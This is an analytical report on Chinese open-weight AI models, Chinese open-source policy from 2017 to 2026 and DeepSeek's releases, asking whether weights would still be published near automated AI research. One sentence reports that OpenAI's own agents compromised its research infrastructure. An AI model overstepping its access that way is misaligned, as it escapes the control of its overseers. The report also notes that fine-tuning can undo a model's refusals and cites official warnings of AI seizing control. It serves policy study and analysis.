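# Chinese open-weight AI models and whether their release would continue near automated AI research

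## What open weights are and why automated AI research raises the stakes

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone may download. Weights are the numbers inside a trained model that determine its output. Most of the leading Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, publish the weights of models nearly as strong as the best in the world. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell access to them. Meta, another American company, released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, in August 2026, but Chinese models now lead this part of the field. *China's AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals* (Lv, 2026) cites a spring 2026 report by Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, which found that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on the site, passing American ones for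 the first time. AI systems have also begun to do a growing part of the work of building AI systems. If a Chinese laboratory developed a model that could do most of that work, the laboratory would have to decide whether to publish the weights, and the Chinese government would have to decide whether to allow it.

### What a set of weights contains

A language model is a large mathematical function. It turns text into numbers, multiplies them by other numbers, called weights, through many layers, and produces a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the training text and, in later stages, until the model's answers score well with human raters or automatic checks. The trained weights are stored as ordinary computer files. Engineers also call weights parameters, and the number of parameters is a rough measure of a model's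 size. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, whose weights the company released on 13 August 2026, has about 2.4 trillion parameters (the "2.4T" in its name), of which about 95 billion ("A95B") are active for any one piece of text.

Anyone with these files and enough hardware can run the model privately, even offline. They can also fine-tune it (continue its training on their own examples), compress it, study its internal workings, or host it and charge others to use it. At one byte per parameter, the Alibaba model takes up about 2.4 terabytes, so loading it would take about thirty Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Compression can cut that by half or more, with some loss of quality. Running a large open-weight model is therefore expensive even though downloading it is free, and most people who work with one rent it from a hosting company.

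Lv distinguishes open weights from full open source, in which the developer usually also discloses the training data, the complete source code and the training process. Without these, others can build on the finished model but cannot repeat its training run or check what data it was trained on. Chinese companies and officials mostly say "open source" for both, and Lv calls DeepSeek's V4 Pro an open-source model in the same article that explains the difference. When a Chinese company promises to open-source a model, it is usually promising the weights and perhaps a technical paper.

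Outsiders can use a closed model only through the developer's own service, either an app or an API, which lets customers' software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. The developer can read the requests, refuse some of them, suspend an account or withdraw the model. Customers can still copy part of a closed model's ability by distillation, which means training another model on its outputs, but this is slower and less complete than having the weights, and the developer has some chance of noticing it. Developers of closed models have also become more secretive about how they make them, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, parameter counts or dataset sizes of several of their largest systems, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

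### Why a release cannot be undone

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot recall them. It can delete its own download page, but anyone who has already downloaded the weights has the complete model, can pass it on, and can run it without contacting the developer. A licence can forbid certain uses, and a government can order websites to take the files down. These measures make the model harder to get or use, mostly for law-abiding companies, but they don't affect copies already on private servers.

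Releasing the weights also weakens the developer's safeguards. Training teaches the model to refuse certain requests, but a short round of fine-tuning can undo much of that training at a tiny fraction of the cost of the original run. The other safeguards are filters, monitors and account checks that run on the developer's own servers, so people who download the model do not receive them. If the developer later discovers a dangerous ability, it can publish a safer version, but people who have the old one may keep it.

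A developer that keeps its weights can still limit work on a model after learning something new about it, as OpenAI did in the summer of 2026. On 20 July, after finding that its own AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026). On 7 August, after preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyberattack abilities, it confined work on the model to more secure environments. Over the following week, the computing power it gave to experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. If the weights had already been on Hugging Face, these measures would have restricted only OpenAI's own staff.

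One partial answer to this objection is that models age. A model that looks formidable one year is ordinary two years later, and the harm it could do shrinks compared with what newer systems allow attackers and defenders to do. This argument has held reasonably well for the models Chinese laboratories have published so far. It is weaker for a model that can build better versions of itself, because anyone who has it need not wait for the developer's next release.

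### Automated AI research by degrees

Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers and engineers with little or no human direction. It will have no single arrival date, because the work consists of many tasks and AI takes them over unevenly. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, proposes a way to track this progress, using a method borrowed from the database of occupations that American economists use to study automation. The paper divides the work into six phases (deciding what to do, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating) and more than sixty tasks, and rates each task from 0 to 5. At level 2, AI speeds up parts of a task while a human drives. At level 3, it does large chunks under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a general request while a human supervises and approves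 the result. At level 5, it works from start to finish with little or no human involvement. Epoch AI concedes that the ratings are subjective and notes that AI could speed up research greatly well before all of it is automated.

In September 2026, OpenAI said that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can complete clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By its count, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. But OpenAI also reported that more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, and that people still chose the research priorities. It aims to have an automated AI researcher, which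 would still work under human supervision, by March 2028.

Anthropic applied Epoch AI's scale to its own research and found that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, as Mint reports in *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share of the code the company merged in May 2026 at more than 80%, which is much higher than 26% because much of research is not programming. Leading a quarter of the work does not make research a quarter faster, because tasks that are hard to automate come to take up more of the researchers' time and limit the overall pace, as OpenAI points out about its own data.

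Both measures are self-reported. OpenAI calls its methods preliminary and uses an AI system to judge whether its agents succeeded. Anthropic drew its index from Slack messages and other internal records, and it acknowledges that the field has no standard method and that AI ratings of AI work may mislead, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined non-public data at Anthropic, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of the redacted evidence also had more than one plausible interpretation. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models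 was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The direction of the trend is credible, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

Chinese developers have made similar claims with less detail. MiniMax marketed its M2.7 model in March 2026 as "self-evolving" and said the model had handled a large share of its own reinforcement-learning research, though Tom's Hardware notes that the benchmarks were internal and that nobody had replicated them. Alibaba's Qwen team says Qwen3.8-Max can program on its own for around 16 days and can reproduce and improve on academic papers, Lv reports. Alibaba made these claims about a tier of model whose weights it had just put online. A laboratory may therefore release a series of models, each somewhat better at research than the last, without ever facing a single clear decision about whether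 to release an automated researcher.

### What the recipients could do with it

People who receive a released chatbot can put it to good or bad use and fine-tune it, but they still need a team of scarce and expensive specialists to make a substantially better model. If the released model could do the specialists' work, its recipients could use it to design, train and test a successor. Google DeepMind warns in its safety policy, quoted in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), that misuse of models that accelerate AI progress could lead to "the unsafe attainment or proliferation of other powerful AI models". Computing power would limit what recipients could do, because researchers, human or artificial, have to test their ideas by running experiments. OpenAI expects this constraint to matter more once other bottlenecks ease. A hobbyist with one graphics card would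 gain little, but a company or government with tens of thousands of chips and few good researchers could gain a great deal, as could the developer's direct competitors.

### What Chinese developers publish now

Chinese AI companies vary more in how openly they release their models than the reputation of the best-known ones suggests. DeepSeek is known for releasing its weights. Baidu first kept its models closed, then published the weights of some flagship models, as Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) describes. ByteDance still keeps its main models closed. Several of these companies have changed course within a year, so the dates in the table matter.

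| Developer | Models | Release practice | Basis and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V and R series | Publishes flagship weights, including the official version of V4 Pro | Lv, August 2026 |
| Alibaba | Qwen | Publishes many smaller models; practice on the top "Max" tier has varied, with the first release of Max weights in August 2026 | Lv, August 2026 |
| Moonshot | Kimi | Publishes flagship weights; Kimi K3 belongs to the summer 2026 wave of open models | Lv, August 2026 |
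| Zhipu (Z.ai) | GLM | Publishes flagship weights; GLM-5.2 belongs to the same wave | Lv, August 2026 |
| MiniMax | M series, H3 | Publishes the weights of its main language models | Lv, August 2026, and earlier company releases |
| Xiaomi | MiMo | Publishes the weights of its language models | Company release of MiMo-V2-Flash, December 2025 |
| Tencent | Hunyuan | Publishes selected models | Company release of Hunyuan-A13B, June 2025 |
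| Baidu | Ernie | Formerly closed; now publishes some flagship weights | Stanford HAI, December 2025 |
| ByteDance | Doubao, Seed | Keeps its flagships closed; has published smaller models | Company release of Seed-OSS-36B, August 2025 |

### Three questions in one

Whether these companies keep publishing weights as their models approach automated research depends on three things. The first is whether a Chinese laboratory will have such a model at all, and how far it will then trail the closed frontier. In March 2026 the best closed model led the best open-weight one by 3.3% on the measure used in Stanford HAI's index. The second is whether the laboratory will want to publish the model. Companies release weights for commercial reasons, which may no longer hold once a model is worth more for the company's own research than as advertising. The third is whether the Chinese state will forbid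 publication, allow it or order it, whatever the laboratory prefers. This became a practical question in October 2026 with draft export controls on advanced models.

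## Open source in Chinese national AI policy, 2017 to early 2026

Chinese leaders wrote open source into national AI policy in 2017, years before any Chinese company had a language model worth publishing, and have kept it there since. They use the term in several ways, often to mean shared software and platforms on which domestic companies can build, so that Chinese industry relies less on foreign suppliers. In diplomacy they mean international cooperation, in which China offers AI technology to other countries, especially poorer ones. Neither use is the same as publishing the weights of the strongest models, which DeepSeek and Moonshot now do and which would matter if a model could automate AI research. Only one of the nine main policy documents is a regulation that companies must obey. Four are plans or opinions on what officials should promote, two are diplomatic statements, and two are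 technical guidance.

### Shared platforms for domestic industry

The State Council, China's cabinet, completed *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) on 8 July and released it on 20 July. The plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also acknowledged that China still trailed developed countries and lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms, high-end chips and software, according to *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017), a translation published by Stanford's DigiChina project.

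The State Council's 2017 New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan made "Open-Source and Open" one of its four basic principles. The State Council undertook to "advocate the concept of open-source sharing" and to have companies, universities and research institutes innovate jointly. The same paragraph calls for converting military results to civilian use and civilian results to military use, so much of the sharing was to take place among Chinese institutions. To put the principle into practice, the plan lists open-source software platforms for big data and AI, cloud services, public datasets, and tools for testing the security of algorithms as things to build. The State Council committed to less internationally, promising to take part in global research and to allocate "innovative resources on a global scale".

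The plan's open-source passages do not mention publishing trained models, and in 2017 there was little reason for them to. Most AI systems did one narrow job, such as recognising faces or speech, and developers mainly shared software libraries for building them. Ngor Luong, an analyst at the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, traces the Chinese open-source projects of this period to the success of the libraries that Google and Facebook had released, and gives Baidu's Apollo software for self-driving cars as an example (Luong 2026, *Two Loops*). In late 2017 the Ministry of Science and Technology also named Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and the speech-recognition company iFlytek as hosts of national "open innovation platforms". "Open" there meant that other companies could build on the host's technology, often through an API. By today's definitions, many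 of the models behind those platforms were closed.

The State Council addressed the plan to provincial governments, ministries and its own institutions, and told them to "carefully implement" it. Officials had to turn it into budgets, projects and local plans. The plan imposed no duties on companies, but they could expect funding and official favour for following it.

Open source entered China's five-year plans, the main statements of its economic policy, in March 2021. In the 14th Five-Year Plan, the National People's Congress, China's legislature, promised to support open-source communities for digital technology and to improve the law on open-source intellectual property. It also encouraged companies to open their software source code, hardware designs and application services. Its priorities for AI research included open-source algorithm platforms, such as the frameworks engineers use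 to train neural networks. American sanctions on Huawei in 2019 help to explain this interest. They stopped Google from supplying its own apps and services for Huawei's new phones, but Huawei could keep using the open-source core of Android, because a government cannot easily take back software that one of its companies has already published.

### A binding rule and a diplomatic promise in 2023

ChatGPT's success led Beijing to regulate generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August. These legally binding measures require companies that offer generative AI to the public in China to keep its output in line with "core socialist values". Companies whose services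 could sway public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

The measures contain no rule on open source. They encourage Chinese innovation in algorithms, frameworks, chips and supporting software, and the sharing of computing power, in line with the earlier plans' support for domestic platforms. They also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. On a plain reading, a laboratory does not become a service provider just by uploading weights to a foreign website, but a company that downloads those weights and runs them as a public chatbot in Shanghai does. Beijing had therefore put binding controls on public services and left the weights themselves largely unregulated. This suits a government mainly worried about what Chinese users read, but gives it much less control over what foreigners do with a Chinese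 model.

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing on 18 October 2023, a day after the United States tightened its export controls on advanced chips. The initiative is a non-binding diplomatic statement in which the Chinese government calls on countries to share AI knowledge and make AI technologies available to the public under open-source terms. It also objects to technological monopolies and to coercive measures that disrupt the supply chain. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) connects the initiative to China's efforts to win over developing countries, since it promises them help to "bridge the gap in AI and its governance capacity".

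"AI technologies" is broad enough to include model weights, which Chinese companies were already publishing, but the drafters did not name them. Alibaba had put the first Qwen weights online that August. Luong, using Epoch AI's database, counts 32 open Chinese models in 2022 and 337 by 2025, and finds that open models overtook closed ones among Chinese releases in 2023. The Chinese government's information office claimed 1,509 in July 2025, but such counts depend heavily on whether they include modified versions of other people's models. On either count, the companies were publishing weights in quantity before the national government asked them to.

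### The 2024 safety framework

China's national cybersecurity standards committee, known as TC260, released the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* on 9 September 2024 to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative. The framework is guidance and carries no penalties. It lists risks, pairs them with technical countermeasures, and recommends policies to government and industry.

TC260 put its main recommendation on open source under supply-chain security. The recommendation repeats the initiative's wording, that China should "make AI technologies available to the public under open-source terms", and adds that the country should jointly develop chips, frameworks and software and diversify its suppliers. It responds to the risk that "certain countries may use unilateral coercive measures", such as export restrictions, to cut off supplies. The passage therefore treats open source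 as a way to protect Chinese industry from American sanctions, whereas the initiative had presented it as a diplomatic offer to the world.

Elsewhere in the framework, TC260 describes dangers relevant to released models but does not yet discuss open weights as a subject. Because developers commonly build applications by fine-tuning a foundation model (a large general-purpose model that others adapt), a security flaw in the original can pass to every model derived from it. It also warns that AI can automate cyberattacks and lower the skill that non-experts need to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. TC260 lists the theft of a model's parameters as a risk because it would leak business secrets, though a company that releases open weights publishes those parameters voluntarily.

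Several of the proposed countermeasures would work poorly on a model that anyone can download. TC260 wants better ways to trace the end use of AI systems to help keep them out of weapons programmes, and it advises service providers to reserve the right to cut off customers who misuse a system. A developer that publishes its weights can do neither with downloaded copies. TC260's advice to exclude sensitive weapons data from training would still help after the weights are published, because every copy would lack that information, at least until someone trains it further.

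In the part on data risks, TC260 says that providing AI models and algorithms abroad "should comply with export control requirements". It does not specify which models those requirements cover or whether a free download counts as providing a model abroad. The Ministry of Commerce later took up both questions in its draft export catalogue of October 2026.

### Models enter the policy in 2025

DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025 showed that a Chinese laboratory could come close to the best American systems while publishing its weights. That summer, the Chinese government updated its national policy to reflect this, first in a diplomatic document and then in a domestic one.

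The Chinese government published the Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. It covers open source in more detail than the 2023 initiative, calling for cross-border open-source communities, rules on open-source compliance, and security guidelines for those communities. It also calls for developers to share technical and interface documentation, and for the free flow of "non-sensitive" technical resources. No one at the time defined which resources were sensitive, and the qualifier leaves Beijing room to withhold some technology while still describing its policy as open. The plan is not binding and does not single out model weights.

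Chinese scholars have since interpreted the action plan as covering models. A Fudan University report lists the supply of open-source models among the ways China carries out the plan, along with training projects and cooperation on digital infrastructure. Cheung and Wang cite a more candid account by Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, who argues that countries using Chinese open models will "naturally accept" the technical standards that come with them. Xi's July 2026 speech in Shanghai and an accompanying plan from the NDRC, the economic planning ministry, continued this appeal to developing countries.

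The State Council published its opinions on the "AI+" initiative on 26 August 2025. The opinions aim to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public services and government, and one paragraph covers open source. In it, the State Council supports open-source AI communities and wants models, tools and datasets to be pooled and opened up. It proposes ways to evaluate and reward open-source contributions, and encourages universities to count them towards students' credits and teachers' records. It also wants China to develop open-source projects with international influence and to help countries of the Global South build their AI abilities.

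The "AI+" opinions are the first of these national documents to name models among the things that Chinese institutions should open. They came about two years after Chinese companies began publishing weights in quantity and seven months after R1. The State Council did not distinguish small models from large ones, or ordinary models from frontier ones, so a company could fully satisfy the paragraph by publishing a small model and keeping its flagship for paying customers, as Alibaba sometimes has. Like the 2017 plan, the opinions instruct ministries and provinces, but use the language of support and encouragement for companies.

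### What the second safety framework says about open weights

TC260 and the national computer emergency response centre, which both answer to the Cyberspace Administration, released version 2.0 of the safety framework on 15 September 2025, three weeks after the "AI+" opinions. According to China Daily (2025), the preface attributes the update partly to advances that were "beyond expectation", including the open-sourcing of small but capable models, which made AI much easier to deploy.

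*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment analysis, calls the new version of the framework the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. The framework develops the earlier point about flaws spreading from a foundation model to models built on it. It adds a risk of deliberate misuse, warning that open-source foundation models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'". This concern is specific to weights because fine-tuning can undo a model's refusals.

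TC260 recommends that developers better assess how flaws spread from foundation models and open-source models, a remedy that Sheehan and Singer reasonably find unsatisfying. Such assessments could help a careful company that builds on someone else's weights, but they would not stop a criminal who wants the dangerous version. The framework does not propose testing a model for dangerous abilities as a condition of release, or withholding the weights of the most capable models.

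To guard against loss of control, the framework calls for human control systems at critical stages, and for circuit breakers and "one-click control" in extreme situations. These measures also would not reach copies of a model that other people run elsewhere.

It is debatable how seriously Beijing takes these passages. Sheehan and Singer note that political content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, and that in practice China still gives development more weight than risk. But they read the framework as chiefly a domestic document. The Cyberspace Administration released it during an annual cybersecurity week in China rather than at the United Nations meetings a week later, and Alibaba and Huawei contributed to it. TC260's guidance also tends to become standards. Four months after version 1.0, the committee published a draft list of the technical standards needed to implement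 it. Ten days after version 2.0, it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks by a system's intelligence and the nature and scale of its use. Such a standard could eventually give regulators a basis for treating frontier models differently from small ones.

### The 15th Five-Year Plan

The National People's Congress approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030, in March 2026. DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) notes that it is the first five-year plan since the spread of today's AI systems and the American-led controls on advanced chips. The plan "identifies the priorities of government work" and gives guidance to society at large, according to its opening, as translated in *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan* by EUCLERA, a European project on Chinese law.

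Luong found that the draft continued the emphasis on open development in the 2017 plan, the 14th Five-Year Plan and "AI+". City News Service, in *As China Maps the Future, AI Keeps Popping Up Everywhere*, reports that the government wants to develop open-source AI ecosystems alongside computing clusters that coordinate with the power grid. This treats open source as one of the foundations of a domestic industry, as in 2017. Neither account describes an obligation on any company or a separate policy for frontier weights.

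Observers disagree about how confident the plan sounds. In MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), the researcher Meicen Sun recalls that five years earlier Chinese science officials still felt they were catching up with the United States, and many researchers noted the new plan's confidence. *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), a commentary published by the Chinese business magazine Caixin, calls the tone on AI "remarkably subdued" for a country whose companies were behind seven of the 28 top-ranked language models.

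| Document | Issuer and force | Platforms and software at home | International cooperation | Publication of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Generation AI Development Plan, July 2017 | State Council; instructs ministries and provinces | Open-source software and hardware platforms | Participation in global research | None |
| 14th Five-Year Plan, March 2021 | National People's Congress; guides government | Open-source communities; encouragement to open source code | Outside the open-source passage | None |
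| Generative AI measures, July 2023 | Seven agencies; binding on public services in China | Home-grown frameworks and chips, without a rule on open source | General exchange and rule-making | None |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Chinese government; diplomatic statement | Opposition to supply-chain disruption | AI technologies under open-source terms | Not named |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0, September 2024 | TC260; guidance | Open ecosystem as supply-chain security | Same phrase as the 2023 initiative | Reuse of foundation models listed as a risk |
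| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | Chinese government; diplomatic statement | Compliance rules and security guidelines | Cross-border communities; "non-sensitive" resources | Not named |
| "AI+" opinions, August 2025 | State Council; instructs ministries and provinces | Open-source communities, with credit for contributors | Help for the Global South | Models named among things to open |
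| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, September 2025 | TC260 and the emergency response centre; guidance | Standards and risk grading | Sharing of information on threats | Misuse of open-source models listed as a risk |
| 15th Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | National People's Congress; guides government | Open-source AI ecosystems | Not reported in connection with open source | Not reported |

### No duty to publish, and no mention of automated research

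No document from 2017 to 2025 requires a company to publish the weights of any model, and published accounts of the 15th Five-Year Plan mention no such requirement. The government instead uses the words "support", "encourage" and "promote". ByteDance has kept its main models closed throughout this period and remains one of the country's leading AI developers, which also suggests that release is voluntary. Luong's paper describes the Chinese approach as "state-directed open AI" and documents subsidies for it, including millions that the governments of Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have invested in open-source AI. But the government also tolerates closed models, so companies can decide whether to release their weights.

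These documents also do not mention AI that does AI research, as far as their published terms and descriptions show. The closest passages are in TC260's first framework and the State Council's "AI+" opinions. The framework warns that AI might one day acquire resources by itself, replicate itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. Automated research differs from self-replication because it would produce a better successor rather than a copy, and it could happen under full human supervision. The "AI+" opinions make scientific research a priority for AI and anticipate faster discovery. Luong notes that academic work with open models already extends to improving AI itself, but the State Council treats AI in research as a source of growth and does not consider whether a model that speeds up AI development should be released openly.

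Officials deciding whether such a model should be released would find in these documents general support for open source, an undefined exception for sensitive technology, and a sentence about complying with export controls. They could cite the documents to justify either releasing the model or withholding it.

### The scholars' draft laws

China has no comprehensive AI law, but legal scholars have written drafts of one that treat open-source developers favorably. The best known is the Model Law on Artificial Intelligence, from a group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences led by Zhou Hui. Cheung and Wang stress that it is independent research that neither the legislature nor the State Council commissioned, and that its full title has always labelled it an expert draft for suggestions. Foreign commentators sometimes mistake it for a government bill.

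The 2024 version of the Model Law would reduce legal liability for open source. A person or organisation that gives away some of the components used to develop AI, as open source, would bear no liability if it clearly disclosed what they do and their security risks. One that gives away a whole AI system as open source could have its liability reduced or removed if it proved that it had set up a compliance system meeting national standards and taken suitable safety measures. A second group of scholars, including Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, published its own draft in March 2024, which also supports open-source communities and treats free, open-source AI more leniently.

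The argument for this leniency is that open-source developers earn little or nothing from each user and cannot supervise what strangers do with their work, so full liability would push them to stop publishing. The objection is that a dangerous model is worse when it is open because its developer cannot supervise users. The Model Law partly addresses this objection by making its exemption for whole systems depend on safety work that the developer does before release. How well that protects anyone would depend on the national standards, which in 2024 barely dealt with open weights.

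Zhou and Zhang have also argued for grading open models by risk and regulating the higher grades more strictly. Other scholars go further. Cheung and Wang report that Huang Li proposed in 2026 that the government keep a "negative list" of models whose weights no one may publish, such as those that could help make chemical or biological weapons or find weaknesses in computer systems. At a court-sponsored roundtable in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers, with a simple filing for ordinary open-source technology, a security assessment and export controls for frontier technology, and in principle no open release of core technology that bears on national security. None of these proposals is law, but they show that expert discussion has moved, in about two years, from how to protect open-source developers towards which models they should not be free to release.

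### Does Beijing loosen when it feels behind?

In an influential account, *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue that Chinese AI policy moves in a cycle. In their view, when the Communist Party sees China as technologically weak, it uses technology to drive growth and regulates lightly. When it feels strong, it "reasserts control through heavy-handed ideological measures". The economy matters too, because a government that needs growth has less room to discipline its technology companies.

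Singer and Sheehan divide the years since 2017 into four periods. In the "Go-Go Era", to early 2020, the state set ambitious targets, investment grew quickly and there were few rules. China's share of the world's equity investment in AI start-ups rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017. In the "Crackdown Era", to late 2022, the party reasserted control over technology companies. ChatGPT then showed how far behind China was, which led to a "Catch-Up Era" of looser rules. Since DeepSeek's success in early 2025, China has been in a "Crossroads Era", in which technological confidence is high and the economy is weak. Singer and Sheehan say this is the first time since 2017 that these two forces have pulled in opposite directions, which makes Beijing's next moves harder to predict.

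The 2017 plan fits the account well, since it frankly acknowledged a gap and made open source a principle. The generative AI measures fit too. The regulator's first draft, in April 2023, would have made companies responsible for the truth and accuracy of their training data. Under the final version, they only had to take effective steps to improve it, and developers who did not serve the Chinese public were exempt. China was then urgently trying to catch up with ChatGPT, so the cycle predicts this softening.

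The 14th Five-Year Plan strengthened official support for open source and encouraged companies to publish their source code, even though it appeared in March 2021, in the middle of the crackdown on technology companies. The party was disciplining those companies over their market power and their influence on the public, and it evidently did not regard shared software as part of that problem.

The evidence from 2025 is mixed. Singer and Sheehan's theory implies that a confident government should have begun to tighten after DeepSeek, and version 2.0 of the safety framework did give open models their first serious official scrutiny. But the framework is not binding, and three weeks earlier the State Council had urged the opening up of models for the first time. Singer and Sheehan can fairly reply that they expected mixed signals at a crossroads, and the 15th Five-Year Plan, which describes domestic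 demand as sluggish, also fits that description. But a theory that accommodates both loosening and tightening after 2025 is hard to test on that period.

These documents suggest that Beijing's support for open source has been steadier than its treatment of technology companies. Cheung and Wang offer a reason that the cycle of confidence and anxiety leaves out. They argue that Beijing backs open weights because China is short of computing power, and outside developers partly make up for the shortage by improving Chinese models for free. The shortage has persisted through both phases of the cycle. Luong puts 2025 AI spending at $350 billion or more for four American technology giants and under $40 billion for China's main cloud companies.

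A Chinese model that could automate AI research would give Beijing more reason for technological confidence than anything since DeepSeek's R1. Singer and Sheehan's explanation therefore suggests that tighter control would be likely, unless a weak economy held Beijing back. Under Cheung and Wang's explanation, the decision whether to release the model would depend on whether outsiders' improvements were still worth more to China than exclusive use of it, and outside help is less valuable when a model can do its own research.

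## DeepSeek: open release as company policy

DeepSeek, founded in Hangzhou in 2023, has published the weights of every flagship model since late 2024. It began doing so before the State Council first urged Chinese institutions to open their models. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, intends to continue, potentially with the company's most advanced models, according to Alex He's *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?* (2026). DeepSeek's reasons for publishing are therefore a good way to judge whether a company would still want to publish a model that could do its researchers' work.

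### From V3 to V4.1

DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024, publishing the weights with a long technical report. The company's own licence allowed commercial use but banned certain applications. The report estimated the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, based on chip rental prices and excluding earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek did not release the training data or the full training code, and it has not offered them in its announcements of later models.

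R1, a reasoning model trained to work through a problem in writing before answering, followed on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek (2025) published a technical report and released the model under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, telling developers to "Distill & commercialize freely!" It also published six smaller models distilled from R1 and let customers train their own models on the outputs of its API. DeepSeek explained the training method in the report but did not release the data and code, so Hugging Face engineers started a project, Open-R1, to rebuild them.

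After a year of updates to V3 and R1, DeepSeek (2026) released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026, publishing the weights and a technical report the same day. V4-Pro had 1.6 trillion parameters, with 49 billion active at a time, and V4-Flash had 284 billion, with 13 billion active. Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4*, noted that both had the MIT licence and that Pro was probably the largest open-weight model yet. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report, describes the design in detail, including the formula that decides which of the model's "expert" networks handle each piece of text, so competitors can copy design choices as well as run the model. DeepSeek also said that its own engineers were already using V4 for coding.

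DeepSeek was slower to release the weights of the official V4 Pro. DeepSeek (2026) announced the model on 13 August without mentioning weights, and Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)*, at first could not confirm that the company would release them. The weights, 893 gigabytes in size, then appeared on Hugging Face. Lv reports that the official version scored 62.7 on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, against 12.8 for the preview, so DeepSeek released the weights of the stronger version as well as the weaker one.

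DeepSeek has since released two versions of V4.1 Flash, in September and October. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026), a survey of open models, includes the October version. On 31 October DeepSeek also published a prototype coding agent, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek drops enhanced coding agent with aim to rival Anthropic* (2026). DeepSeek's release list up to mid-November contains no successor to V4 Pro, so it is not yet known whether the company will release its next flagship openly.

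### What DeepSeek gets in return

DeepSeek earns nothing directly from downloads, so it must benefit in other ways, most visibly through fame. A week after R1's release, DeepSeek's app topped Apple's US download chart and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day. Cheung and Wang report that a Zhipu product director said R1 changed his company's mind about publishing weights.

This kind of fame does not last. Reuters' *DeepSeek releases official V4 Pro model as it steps up expansion* (2026) describes DeepSeek trying to regain ground after strong releases by Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax, Alibaba and ByteDance. A laboratory that publishes for its reputation has to publish something impressive each time, which pushes it to release its best model. Fame also brings restrictions abroad. Brand and Lambert report that in October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security issued an order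 restricting DeepSeek and its models in federal civilian procurement.

Reputation helps with recruitment. In a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, Liang argued that secrecy gives only temporary protection and that DeepSeek's lasting advantage is its team. He added that the company loses little by publishing and that engineers enjoy seeing others build on their work. A company that depends on scarce researchers has good reason to let them publish, but it would have less reason if AI did most of the research.

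Yoon argues in *Why China is suddenly flooding the market with powerful AI models* that outside developers also refine Chinese models, so the laboratories don't bear all the cost. Outsiders test the models too. According to Reuters, independent testers found in the summer of 2026 that the cheap V4 Flash was beating the preview of V4 Pro, although they could have learned this through an API. The MIT licence doesn't require anyone to give improvements back to DeepSeek, and Yoon acknowledges that foreign companies could refine a Chinese model and outcompete its maker. DeepSeek can count only on what outsiders choose to make public, such as papers, bug reports and better software for running its models.

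Open release also helps Chinese chipmakers, a benefit more specific to China. An AI chip performs well only when its software suits the model running on it, and most developers write first for Nvidia. Cheung and Wang point out that if the weights are public, Huawei and its domestic rivals can tune their chips to the model without negotiating with DeepSeek. Liang has told investors that China has about 5% of America's computing power and that Chinese products are rapidly eroding Nvidia's software advantage. In August 2025 DeepSeek said it had chosen a number format in V3.1 to suit Chinese chips that would soon be released.

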